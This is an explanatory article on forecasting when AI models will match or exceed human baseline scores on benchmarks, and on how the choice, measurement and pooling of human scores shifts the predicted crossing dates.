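# Using human scores to forecast when AI will saturate a benchmark

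## What a human score on an AI test is, and what saturation means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI researchers use to compare systems. Many benchmarks also come with a human score, which is the score that a group of people got on the same tasks. Forecasters use it to turn the vague question of when AI will be good at something into one that a date can answer. They plot the best AI score over time, extend the trend, and find the date when it meets the human score. The most common mistake in such a forecast is to treat that date as the end of the test's useful life, because the two can be years apart.

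The tasks can be very simple. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019), a survey of language tests, gives the example of a trophy that won't go into a suitcase "because it was too big". The system has to say what was too big, which requires knowing that a container must be larger than its contents, since the grammar allows either answer. If "big" is changed to "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. A benchmark may have anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands of such items, along with an answer key and a rule for turning right and wrong answers into a score. The simplest rule is accuracy, the share of items a system gets right. Designers often keep the test items private, so that nobody can train a system on them, and publish the results in a ranking called a leaderboard.

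Some benchmarks bundle several tests. GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks from 2018, averages the nine results into one score out of 100.

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people obtained on a benchmark under stated conditions. For GLUE's baseline, reported in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), Nangia and Bowman hired non-experts through an online platform and taught them each task with brief instructions and 20 examples. Five workers answered each sampled item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. "Human level on GLUE" therefore means the score these briefly trained workers reached by voting, which was 87.1. Nangia and Bowman call this a conservative estimate, and linguistics PhD students in an earlier study did score 4.9 points higher on one of the nine tasks.

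### Why the line is usually a human score

A score of 60% means little alone. It is barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer, where guessing gets about 50%, but it is impressive on an exam where specialists average 62%. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out that the real floor is the score from guessing, and that mislabelled items can keep even a perfect system from scoring 100%. They argue that the best remedy would be to work out a floor and a top for every benchmark by hand, but nobody has done so for the vast majority. For those benchmarks, a published human score is the most convenient reference.

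A human score also lets people plot different tests on one chart. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, expresses each year's best model score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% above that baseline. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) sets the first models' score at minus one and the human score at zero. Both methods put tests such as image recognition and competition mathematics on the same axis, where one horizontal line marks the human score.

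Charting scores as a percentage of the human baseline is convenient, but it doesn't show the highest score attainable in practice on each test. Suppose that score is 95% on two tests, and people score 70% on the first and 90% on the second. A model at 105% of the human baseline would get 73.5% of the items right on the first test, well below the ceiling, and 94.5% on the second, with almost no room left to improve.

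A forecast also needs a threshold, which is the score AI is predicted to reach. The crossing date is the date on which the best AI score reaches it. Any score could serve as the threshold, but readers are more interested in a forecast that AI will match people than in one that it will score 80%. Benchmark makers have encouraged this interest. Nangia and Bowman, for example, offered their human score expressly as a target.

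The ceiling is the highest score a benchmark allows in practice, given the wrong or ambiguous entries in its answer key. Headroom is the distance between a given score and the ceiling. Early papers used "headroom" differently. Nangia and Bowman meant the gap between machine and human scores, as if the human score were the highest possible. Yet in their own results, the language model BERT beat the human annotators by more than 12 points on a task that used pairs of questions from the website Quora, partly because they could not find simple instructions for the annotators that matched the official answers.

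### Three meanings of saturation

Researchers commonly call a benchmark "saturated", but they mean at least three different things by it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has no agreed definition.

In the first meaning, a benchmark is saturated when the best model has reached the human score. Kiela and colleagues use this meaning when they write that GLUE saturated within a year, and their chart of "benchmark saturation" sets human performance at zero. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) calls a dataset saturated when the leading models match human performance within the margin of error.

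The second meaning is that scores have come close to the maximum. Ott and colleagues use the word for a benchmark that has reached its inherent ceiling. They distinguish this from two other causes of a flat curve, a technology that has stopped improving and researchers who have lost interest. Vanessa Parli, then associate director of research programmes at Stanford HAI, used the word more loosely in the institute's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview about that year's index. She said most benchmarks had reached 80–90% accuracy, with little left to gain. Her example was ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph. The best system reached 91% in 2021 and gained 0.1 points the following year. One flat year is weak evidence of saturation, though, because either of the other two causes would produce the same curve.

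In the third meaning, which doesn't involve human scores, a benchmark is saturated when the top models can no longer be told apart. Stanford HAI's 2026 index defines saturation as scores so high that a test no longer distinguishes between models. Akhtar and colleagues require that the differences between the top models be too small to separate from chance and that their scores be near the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. They leave out human scores because many tests have no human baseline or an inconsistently measured one, and because models that all exceed the human baseline may still differ clearly from one another.

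They found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, using a saturation index computed from the spread of the top five scores. That count probably includes some stagnated tests, because the index measures how close the top scores are to each other and can be high even when those scores are low. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since applied the same definition and index to seven writing benchmarks.

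The third definition, with both its conditions, is the most useful for forecasters. It concerns whether the test still works as a measure, and a test can stop working before AI passes the human score or long after. From here on, "saturation" has this third definition unless stated otherwise.

### One invented test, three dates

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have official answers so wrong or ambiguous that no system can be expected to match them, so the ceiling is 95%. A group of university graduates takes the test and averages 70%. The table gives invented scores for the five best models at the start of each year.

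| Start of | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Headroom of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 55% | 51% | 46% | 44% | 40% | 40 points |
| Year 2 | 72% | 67% | 62% | 58% | 55% | 23 points |
| Year 3 | 91% | 86% | 81% | 76% | 72% | 4 points |
| Year 4 | 94% | 94% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1 point |

By the start of year 2 the best model has passed the graduates, so the test is saturated under the first meaning. The best model could still gain 23 points, however, and the ranking of the models is clear. A year later the best score is close to the maximum, which satisfies the second meaning. The test can still separate the top two models, because the leader is five points ahead and, with 1,000 questions, chance accounts for a difference of up to about three points between scores in that range. Only at the start of year 4 are the top five models within a single point of one another,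 a gap that chance could easily explain. A forecast of "saturated by year 2" would be right under the first meaning but two years early if saturation means that the test can no longer separate the top models.

The gap depends heavily on the human score. If the test's makers had recruited specialists who averaged 94%, AI would have passed the human score in the last year too, and all three events would have fallen close together. This may be why the meanings blurred. On a test where people do nearly as well as anyone can, which meaning a writer intends makes little practical difference.

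Models can pass the human baseline on a real test without reaching 90%. In the same 2023 interview, Parli cited a benchmark of open-ended questions about images on which the best model scored 84.3% and people scored about 80%.

### From GLUE to the tests of 2026

Listing a human score on the leaderboard became common with language tests at the end of the 2010s. The average score on GLUE was 70.0 when the benchmark launched. By 24 May 2019 the best system had 83.9, still below the 87.1 that Nangia and Bowman had just measured for people. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by early July, about six weeks later, a system had passed the human score with 88.4.

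SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, and its designers built a human comparison into it. They wanted tasks that existing systems could not do but most college-educated English speakers could. They tested a machine and a group of people on each remaining candidate task, and dropped those that were too easy for the machine or that people could not do without extensive training. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that all eight tasks in the final set had a human score, obtained by majority vote among annotators. The gap between BERT's scores and people's was the evidence that the new test was worth having. That gap closed in under two years. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) gives a score of 90.3 for a model named DeBERTa, against a human baseline of 89.8.

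Both tests are now obsolete, and so are several of the harder ones that followed. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers can't be found with a web search, appeared at the end of 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, dates its saturation to the winter of 2025 and considers it a success for having lasted two years. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions meant to stay hard for AI, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 index. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" evaluations in its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its current tests include Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out tasks at a computer's command line, and the hard subset of CritPt v2, a science test.

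Some of the newest benchmarks don't fit well with the older pattern, in which AI scores rise over time toward a human score. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of research problems that no mathematician has solved, so the human score starts at zero and an AI would exceed it by solving one problem.

A different difficulty is that a test can look saturated under one scoring rule but not under another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google test of 544 prompts that people find easy. The five best models get 96–98% right on a single try, so the test looks nearly saturated. But the same five average 85.8% when they have to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a prompt. A forecast therefore has to name the scoring rule as well as the test.

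### The steps of a forecast

A forecaster who wants a crossing date, or a reader who wants to judge someone else's, has the following work to do.

1. Choose whose score sets the threshold. On the invented test, graduates put the line at 70% and specialists at 94%, and the two crossing dates are about two years apart.
2. Check how the human score was measured: how many people took part, what they knew beforehand, and whether the figure describes one person or a vote.
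3. Fit a curve to the best AI scores and read off the crossing date.
4. Place people and models on one scale, if the question covers many tests at once.
5. Find the ceiling. It limits how high the curve can go, and it shows how much headroom will be left after the crossing.
6. Compare the forecast with the outcome, and look at how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out.
7. Decide what the crossing shows about the AI system, beyond its score on this one test.

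## Choosing whose score sets the threshold

On the invented test, choosing specialists over graduates moved the crossing date by about two years. The gap between human scores can be wider on real tests. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented MMLU, a collection of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Guessing gets 25% of them right. Untrained workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, got 34.5%. The paper gives 89.8% for experts.

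A forecaster who chose 34.5% as the threshold would have had nothing to predict, because the language model GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the same paper. Models stayed below the expert score for years. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists GPT-4o at 88.0%, just below the expert score, and o1, a newer model trained to reason at length before answering, at 90.8%, just above it.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated MMLU's expert score without testing any experts. Many of the questions come from practice material for real exams, and for these they used the 95th-percentile score of the exam's candidates, which is around 87% on the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such figure, they made an "educated guess". The 89.8% therefore represents an imaginary panel, with a top medical candidate answering the medical questions and a top law candidate the legal ones. One person is unlikely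 to be that good at all 57 subjects.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, tested people, but only six. MATH has 12,500 problems from high school competitions. The six, all university students, had an hour to solve 20 randomly chosen problems and had to calculate by hand. They solved 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. The lowest score, 40%, came from a computer science PhD student who doesn't especially like mathematics. One of the two scores of 90% came from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who lost marks only through slips in arithmetic. This 50-point gap is between two individuals, and one more slip would have lowered either score by five points. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 60.3%, above the PhD student but below the medallist, and o1 scored 94.8%, above both.

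On GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions of the science test GPQA, scores differ even among people labeled experts. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that collected published human scores for 17 benchmarks, lists two expert scores, 81.2% for people who have or are pursuing a PhD in the question's field and 69.7% for PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited. Skilled people with PhD training in other fields scored 21.9%.

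That last score is worse than the 25% expected from guessing, probably because GPQA selected Diamond questions that experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. This selection also raises the scores of the experts whose answers were used to make it. OpenAI's recruits answered the questions later, so their answers didn't affect the selection, which may partly explain why they scored lower.

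OpenAI announced in 2024 that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on these questions, but that was true for only the lower of the two expert scores. With a single attempt per question, o1 got 77.3%, which is above the lower score of 69.7% and below the higher score of 81.2%. A forecaster using the higher score as the threshold would have had to wait for a later model to cross it. The choice no longer mattered by December 2025, when OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-5.2, which is above both scores.

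Writers who copy a human score often lose track of whose it was. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a documentation page for running the test, credits the 69.7% to the original GPQA paper. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists scores of 65% for PhD experts and 34% for skilled non-experts on the same 198 questions, though those figures seem to belong to the larger GPQA set. A reader looking up PhD experts' score on this test can therefore find 65%, 69.7% or 81.2%.

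### Which people fit which claim

A forecaster has to decide which people to use and how to turn their answers into one score. These are the usual options.

| Human score | How to get it | Claim it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | Mean score of people with no training in the subject | AI does this as well as an ordinary person |
| Skilled generalist | Mean score of able, educated people working outside their own field | AI does as well as a capable person who is new to the subject |
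| Domain expert | Mean score of people trained in the subject of each question | AI answers as well as the specialist one would otherwise ask |
| Best individual | Highest score of any one person | AI beats everybody who took the test |
| Majority vote | Score of a group's most common answers | AI does better than several people who settle on one answer |
| Solved by anyone | Share of items that at least one person got right | AI solves more of the test than the whole group between them |

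On a test that covers several fields, a "domain expert" score usually combines the scores of different specialists, with physicists answering the physics questions and biologists the biology questions. Suppose a physicist took all of GPQA Diamond alone and a third of the questions were physics. At 81.2% on those and 21.9% on the rest, the physicist would score about 42%. GPT-4 got 39% on GPQA when the test came out in 2023, according to OpenAI. By this rough estimate, it was already close to one scientist working alone but far below the experts' published score. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they support different claims, one about a single scientist and the other about a group of specialists.

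A threshold based on the best individual score depends on how many people the testers recruit. The best score among six students is usually easier to beat than the best among six hundred, even if the larger group is no better on average.

A mean can also be far from most people's scores. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 online workers on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. People averaged 64.2% on the harder half of the puzzles, with three attempts at each. Yet a third of the participants solved every puzzle they tried, normally five, and a sixth solved none.

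### One score from several people

Nangia and Bowman's human score for GLUE was a vote among five workers, and votes tend to score higher than individuals. On 100 questions from *SWAG* (2018), a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a video caption, a single crowd worker got 82.8%, a majority vote of three got 85% and a vote of five got 88%. The vote of five also beat an "expert", the SWAG paper's first author, who got 85.0%.

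The gain is smaller than simple probability would suggest. If every worker had an 82.8% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time and a majority of five about 96%. The real votes fell well short of that, presumably because people tend to get the same questions wrong. Voting corrects one person's careless mistakes, but it makes results worse on questions that most people get wrong, because the majority outvotes the few who know the answer.

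"Solved by anyone" treats those few in the opposite way, since one correct answer is enough. About ten people tried each of the harder ARC puzzles, and for 98.8% of the puzzles at least one of them succeeded within three attempts. The average score for the same people on the same puzzles was 64.2%. Extra attempts explain little of this gap, since with one attempt each the average was 47.8% and the pooled score, which counts a puzzle as solved if anyone solved it, was 95.8%. LeGris and colleagues use the pooled score to argue that ordinary people can in principle solve nearly all the puzzles. It's good evidence for that, but it doesn't measure how well any one person did.

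AI researchers have a name for the equivalent score of a model. It is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it for Codex, a model that writes programs. They generated n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

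where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all wrong, so one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one is right. The final figure is the average over all problems. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k in effect lets an oracle, someone who already knows which attempts are correct, pick the best of the k. Without the oracle, most of the gain from extra attempts disappears. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests that check the programs to pick the best of 100. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. A pooled human score relies on the same kind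 of oracle, because if only one of ten people answers correctly, it takes the answer key to identify the right answer.

### Eight teams and 23 problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of about 300 original mathematics problems, the hardest of which challenge even Fields Medal winners. To get a human baseline, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* invited mathematicians to Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025. About 40 subject experts and exceptional undergraduates competed in eight teams of four or five. They had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

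Epoch AI chose the problems partly to suit the participants. Seven were "general" problems within reach of a strong undergraduate. The other sixteen were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, matched to the experts taking part. Epoch AI did this because models already know far more mathematics than any single person, and it wanted to compare reasoning. The choice is defensible, but it makes the result weak evidence of how the same people would do on FrontierMath as a whole.

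The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Combined, they solved 8 of the 23 problems, or 35%, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the best model on FrontierMath, solved five, or 22%, all of which at least one team had also solved. It beat the average team by little more than half a problem, which is roughly a tie on so short a test. It solved three fewer problems than all the teams combined.

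Both human scores follow from the pass@k formula if each team counts as one attempt. With n = 8 and k = 1, a problem that c teams solved contributes c/8, and averaging over the 23 problems gives the 19%. With k = 8, a problem contributes 1 if any team solved it and 0 otherwise, which gives the 35%. The model's 22% comes from one attempt at each problem, so it is comparable to the 19%. Comparing it with the 35% would give people eight attempts at each problem and the model one.

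For a fair comparison with the 35%, o4-mini-medium would need eight attempts at the same 23 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that a later model, GPT-5, solved 29% of the main FrontierMath set in one run and 43% at least once in eight runs. This suggests that extra attempts can add about 14 points, which is close to the 16-point gap between the average team's score and the share of problems solved by at least one team, although the two sets of problems are different.

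Eight runs of one model are an imperfect analogy for eight teams, because the runs are more alike. A collection of different models might be a closer match, and Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems in the main set had been solved at least once by a model in its records. None of the human teams had experts in all four advanced fields, so Epoch AI considers 19% a little too low as a human baseline. Pooling the teams' results supplied the missing expertise, but on problems where every team already had the right expert, it only added attempts. Epoch AI therefore considers 35% too high, and puts human performance on the competition problems somewhere between 20% and 30%.

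### Reweighting by difficulty

A forecast about FrontierMath needs a human score for the whole benchmark, but the competition had a different mix of problems. Epoch AI sorts FrontierMath into three tiers of difficulty. The last column of the table, calculated from Epoch AI's percentages, shows how much one competition problem counts when the tiers are weighted as they are in the full benchmark.

| Tier | Competition | Full benchmark | One problem counts for |
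|---|---|---|---|
| 1, about undergraduate level | 17% (4 problems) | 20% | 5 points |
| 2, about graduate level | 13% (3 problems) | 40% | 13.3 points |
| 3, about research level | 70% (16 problems) | 40% | 2.5 points |

Reweighting multiplies the share of problems solved in each tier by that tier's weight in the full benchmark, then adds up the results. For example, a hypothetical team that solved three of the four Tier 1 problems, one of the three Tier 2 problems and none of the Tier 3 problems would have a raw score of 4 out of 23, or 17%. Its reweighted score would be three quarters of 20 points plus a third of 40 points, or 28%. Reweighting raised the actual average team score from 19% to about 30%, and the combined score, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, from 35% to 52%.

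Epoch AI doubts the adjustment because the same arithmetic gives o4-mini-medium about 37%, nearly double the 19% it had actually scored on the full benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that the Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems in the competition were easier than others in the same tiers. The small number of problems makes this worse, since three Tier 2 problems carry 40% of the reweighted score and each counts for more than five research-level problems.

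If the method exaggerated the human scores as much as the model's, the corrected figures would be about 15% and 27%. The error may differ for people, so those numbers are no better founded than 30% and 52%, but they do show that the competition is weak evidence for a threshold on the full test. Epoch AI nevertheless settled on 30–50% as the most informative human range and expected models to be clearly above it by the end of 2025. The problems have also changed since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of them.

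### A rule for choosing

Before looking at any human score, the forecaster should write down the claim, including which people the model is compared with and how many attempts each side gets. The threshold is then the score of those people, with their answers combined in the same way as the model's. A model's score from one attempt is compared with the mean score of individuals, or of teams if the claim is about teams. If the model is scored on its most common answer over several attempts, the human score should come from a majority vote. A human "solved by anyone" score is compared with the model's pass@k, where k is the number of people or teams who tried each problem.

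*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI tests in chemistry and biology, similarly requires developers to justify using a human summary figure that is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's. Developers are also supposed to report important differences between the human test and the AI test.

The mismatch can also favour the model. OpenAI announced that o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the country's mathematical olympiad. The ranking was based on a score of 13.9 out of 15, which o1 reached when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts at each problem. With one attempt per problem, it averaged 11.1. The scoring program didn't use an answer key, so 13.9 is a fair score for the whole system, but the students sat the exam only once. Anyone forecasting that AI will match top students should state whether the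 AI may use 1,000 attempts.

Sometimes no published score fits the claim. To estimate when AI will answer science questions as well as a specialist in the field, a forecaster can run the forecast on GPQA Diamond twice, with thresholds of 69.7% and 81.2%, and report both dates. The problem is harder when the only available score comes from the wrong people, such as the 34.5% from MMLU's crowd workers, which can't stand in for a score from professionals. It is then better to change the claim to fit the people who took the test. For example, the FrontierMath results support a forecast of when a model will, in one attempt, outscore the average of eight mixed teams on those 23 problems. That threshold is 19%, and o4-mini-medium had already passed it.

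## Checking how the human score was measured

A human score can come from the right kind of people and still be a poor threshold, because it also depends on how the testers ran the test. A forecaster should check who took it, which items they answered, what time and tools they had, how their answers were combined into one score, and whether the model worked under the same conditions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* audits two well-known language benchmarks, SuperGLUE and SQuAD, on most of these points. In SQuAD, people and models answer questions by marking a phrase in a Wikipedia paragraph.

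SuperGLUE's overall score is an average over eight tasks. Wang and colleagues tested people on four of them and took the other four human scores from earlier papers, so the human average of 89.8 combines scores measured in several ways. In the table, a dash marks a detail that the audit doesn't give. If a task has two measures, the human score is their average.

| Task | Items people answered | Method of scoring | Hourly pay | Human score |
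|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 100 of 3,245 (3%) | Vote of five | $23.75 | 89.0 |
| CommitmentBank: does the speaker believe a statement? | 100 of 250 (40%) | Vote of five | $23.75 | 97.4 |
| COPA: choosing a cause or effect | 100 of 500 (20%) | Vote of five | $23.75 | 100.0 |
| WSC: what a pronoun refers to | All 146 | Vote of five | $23.75 | 100.0 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 500 of 3,000 (17%) | Vote of five | $17 | 93.6 |
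| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 300 of 1,400 (21%) | Average of individuals | – | 80.0 |
| MultiRC: which answers about a paragraph are true? | All 166 | Vote of four | – | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD: filling in a missing name | All 10,000 | – | $3.60 | 91.5 |

The 3,000 for RTE is the audit's figure. Wang and colleagues print 300, which must be a slip, since people answered 500.

### Who took the test

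For the four tasks they tested themselves, Wang and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk and gave them up to 30 practice items, letting them see the right answer after each. Only workers who finished at least five items and scored at or above the median took the real test. The human score on these tasks therefore reflects roughly the better half of a trained group, and an unselected group would probably have done worse. The requirement for RTE was lower. Workers needed 65% on 20 practice items, where guessing gets about half right.

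The number of people also varied widely. ReCoRD used 2,257 workers, while WiC's score comes from four sets of 100 items, with one annotator per set.

Pay matters because badly paid workers have little reason to be careful. The audit suggests that ReCoRD's pay of $3.60 an hour may partly explain why models beat people there by so much. By 2023 the best model led people by 4.7 points on ReCoRD and by 7.8 on MultiRC, where the pay is unknown. Those were its two largest leads on any task. This is only a suspicion, since the tasks differ in other ways and the audit didn't retest anyone at better pay.

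Incomplete instructions can also lower a human score. WiC's annotators decided whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, without seeing dictionary definitions. The auditors put six WiC items, including some they considered doubtful, to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. One item paired "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" with "a dedicated line". The official answer is that "line" means the same in both, but 14 of the 25 disagreed. The majority contradicted the official answer on three of the six items, a score of 50%, mostly because nobody had told them how finely to divide the meanings of a word.

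### Which items they answered

On BoolQ, people answered 100 questions and models answered 3,245. If the 100 happened to be easier than the rest, the human score is too high, and if they were harder, it is too low. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error, which for a share of correct answers p on n randomly chosen items is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 90% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the score on the full test could plausibly be from 84% to 96%.

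A forecaster can convert this into time by dividing it by the rate of progress. If the best AI score rises by 10 points a year, an error of 6 points in the threshold makes the forecast crossing date about seven months too early or too late, even if the AI curve is exactly right. If the score rises by 5 points a year, the error is about 14 months.

Scoring the model on the same 100 items people answered is an easy partial remedy, because neither then gets an easier set. This only works if the benchmark's makers publish which items people answered, and the audit recommends that they release every individual answer.

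The formula accounts for random error from the choice of items but not from the choice of people, which can be much larger. The six students who took the MATH test averaged 71.7%, but their scores varied widely. Treating them as a random sample of similar students gives a standard error of 7.6 points. Because there were only six, the 95% interval is wider than two standard errors and extends about 20 points either way. If AI scores rise 10 points a year, that makes the forecast date uncertain by nearly two years in each direction.

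### What time and tools they had

People do better with more time, a calculator or an internet connection, so a human score means little without those details. The organisers of the FrontierMath competition stated both the time limit and the tools, but many benchmarks leave such details out. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) reviewed 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images. Only 49 report a human baseline, and 28 of those don't say how many people took part. Only one benchmark states a time limit, and only one gives the screen resolution. The paper acknowledges that the original testers may have been careful, but readers have no way to find out.

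Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten image benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and collected responses from 153 people. In some trials the image appeared for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for the eyes to move. In others, people looked for as long as they liked. The question came before or after the image.

Online participants who answered the two-choice questions were 66.9% accurate when they had only a glimpse and saw the question afterwards. Accuracy rose to 75.8% when they had unlimited time but still saw the question last, and to 81.0% when they had unlimited time and saw the question first. The gap between the first and last conditions is 14 points overall and 24 on one benchmark, RealWorldQA. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and six beat those who had unlimited time and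 saw the question first.

The 14-point gap exaggerates the problem for a forecaster, because few testers would give people 80 milliseconds and call the result a human baseline. A forecaster is more likely to encounter the difference of about 5 points between showing the question before the image and showing it after. A tester could easily choose either order without mentioning it, and if AI scores rise 10 points a year, the choice would move the crossing date by about six months.

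Three of the ten benchmarks had published human scores to compare with the new ones.

| Benchmark | Published human score | Glimpse, question afterwards | Question first, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 66.5% | 87.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 65.1% | 82.5% |
| V* | 98.95% | 48.0% | 60.6% |

Winoground's published score is close to the best new one, but MMVP's is 13 points higher and V*'s is 38 points higher. These comparisons are rough because the published scores cover the full tests in their original format, while the new ones cover 96 two-choice items from each. But the difference in format doesn't obviously explain the gaps, since two choices should make a test easier, and MMVP's published score counts an answer only if the person also gets a paired question right.

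The gap between the two human scores on V* is most likely due to how the images were displayed. The questions ask about small details in large images, and Kang and colleagues showed every image at a fixed width of at most 6.7 inches, with no way to zoom in. Some details may have been too small to see. Neither 98.95% nor 60.6% is wrong, but choosing one over the other would move a forecast by almost four years if AI scores rise by 10 points a year.

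### How the answers became one score

SuperGLUE's average human score combines votes on some tasks with individual scores on others. The human score of 80.0 on WiC is the average for individual annotators, and a vote might have raised it. WiC is one of the tasks on which people still outscored the best models in 2023, so using a vote would probably have widened their lead.

SQuAD1.1, the first widely used version of SQuAD, measured human performance by comparing workers' answers with each other. It collected at least three answers to each question from workers paid $9 an hour, who were supposed to answer five questions in two minutes. One worker's answer was treated as the human attempt, and the others' were treated as the correct answers. If that worker marks "in 1925" and the other two mark "1925", all three understood the paragraph, but the first gets no credit under a rule that requires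 an exact match. This score measures how often people mark the same words, which is probably lower than how often they are right.

SQuAD2.0 added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. Its human score came from a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. Annotators had a minute per question and were paid $10.50 an hour. The best systems beat the human score by 8.3 points on SQuAD1.1 and by 4.1 on SQuAD2.0. The smaller margin on SQuAD2.0 may come partly from the fairer scoring, but the questions changed as well, so we can't tell how much from the margins alone.

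### Whether the model faced the same conditions

People saw at most 30 practice items for BoolQ, while the standard training set for models has 9,427. A model with that much practice can learn patterns in a particular test that have little to do with understanding. In CommitmentBank, for example, the audit found that a statement is mostly labelled true if its exact words appear in the text, and false if those words follow a phrase like "don't think". A model can learn that rule from 250 training examples. A person who judges each text by its meaning may lose marks by ignoring the rule.

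Newer models often take a test without special training on it, which removes this advantage, but differences in format remain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how three AI companies reported tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three.

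One of those comparisons, on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, gave the experts a harder format than the model. The experts had to select every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one answer, but 44% and 35% respectively when they had to select all the correct ones. An expert score from the harder version is therefore too low a threshold for a model taking the easier one, and a forecast based on it will put the crossing date too early.

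Humans and AI may also have taken the test years apart. For example, researchers last measured the score of superforecasters (people selected for their record of accurate predictions) in 2024.

### The SuperGLUE crossing of January 2021

Microsoft announced in January 2021 that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE. People scored 89.8. A single copy of DeBERTa scored 89.9, and an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several copies, scored 90.3. Google's T5 + Meena had also passed the human score by early January, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*.

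A lead of half a point is within the sampling error of the human score. The formula gives standard errors of 3.1 points for BoolQ, 2.3 for WiC, 1.1 for RTE and about 1.0 for CommitmentBank. WSC, MultiRC and ReCoRD add nothing because people answered the whole test. COPA adds nothing either, though only because the formula returns zero for a perfect score. The error of the eight-task average is then

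√(3.1² + 2.3² + 1.1² + 1.0²) / 8 ≈ 0.5 points

so the 95% interval runs from about 88.8 to 90.8, and both DeBERTa scores fall inside it. This is a low estimate of the error, since it leaves out differences between people.

Faults in the method could matter as much. Each task counts for an eighth of the average, so if poor pay or unclear instructions lowered the human score on a single task by four points, that would account for the ensemble's lead. MultiRC is an obvious candidate, because its human score is 66.9 and there is no record of what the annotators earned.

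Even so, the crossing date is fairly reliable. The best score in Wang and colleagues' paper was 71.5 in mid-2019, so models gained roughly 12 points a year up to January 2021. At that rate, a human score one point higher would have delayed the crossing by about a month, or somewhat longer if progress was already slowing near the top. A forecaster who had predicted early 2021 would have been right for practical purposes. But SuperGLUE's human score was not precise enough to support the announcement that models had surpassed people.

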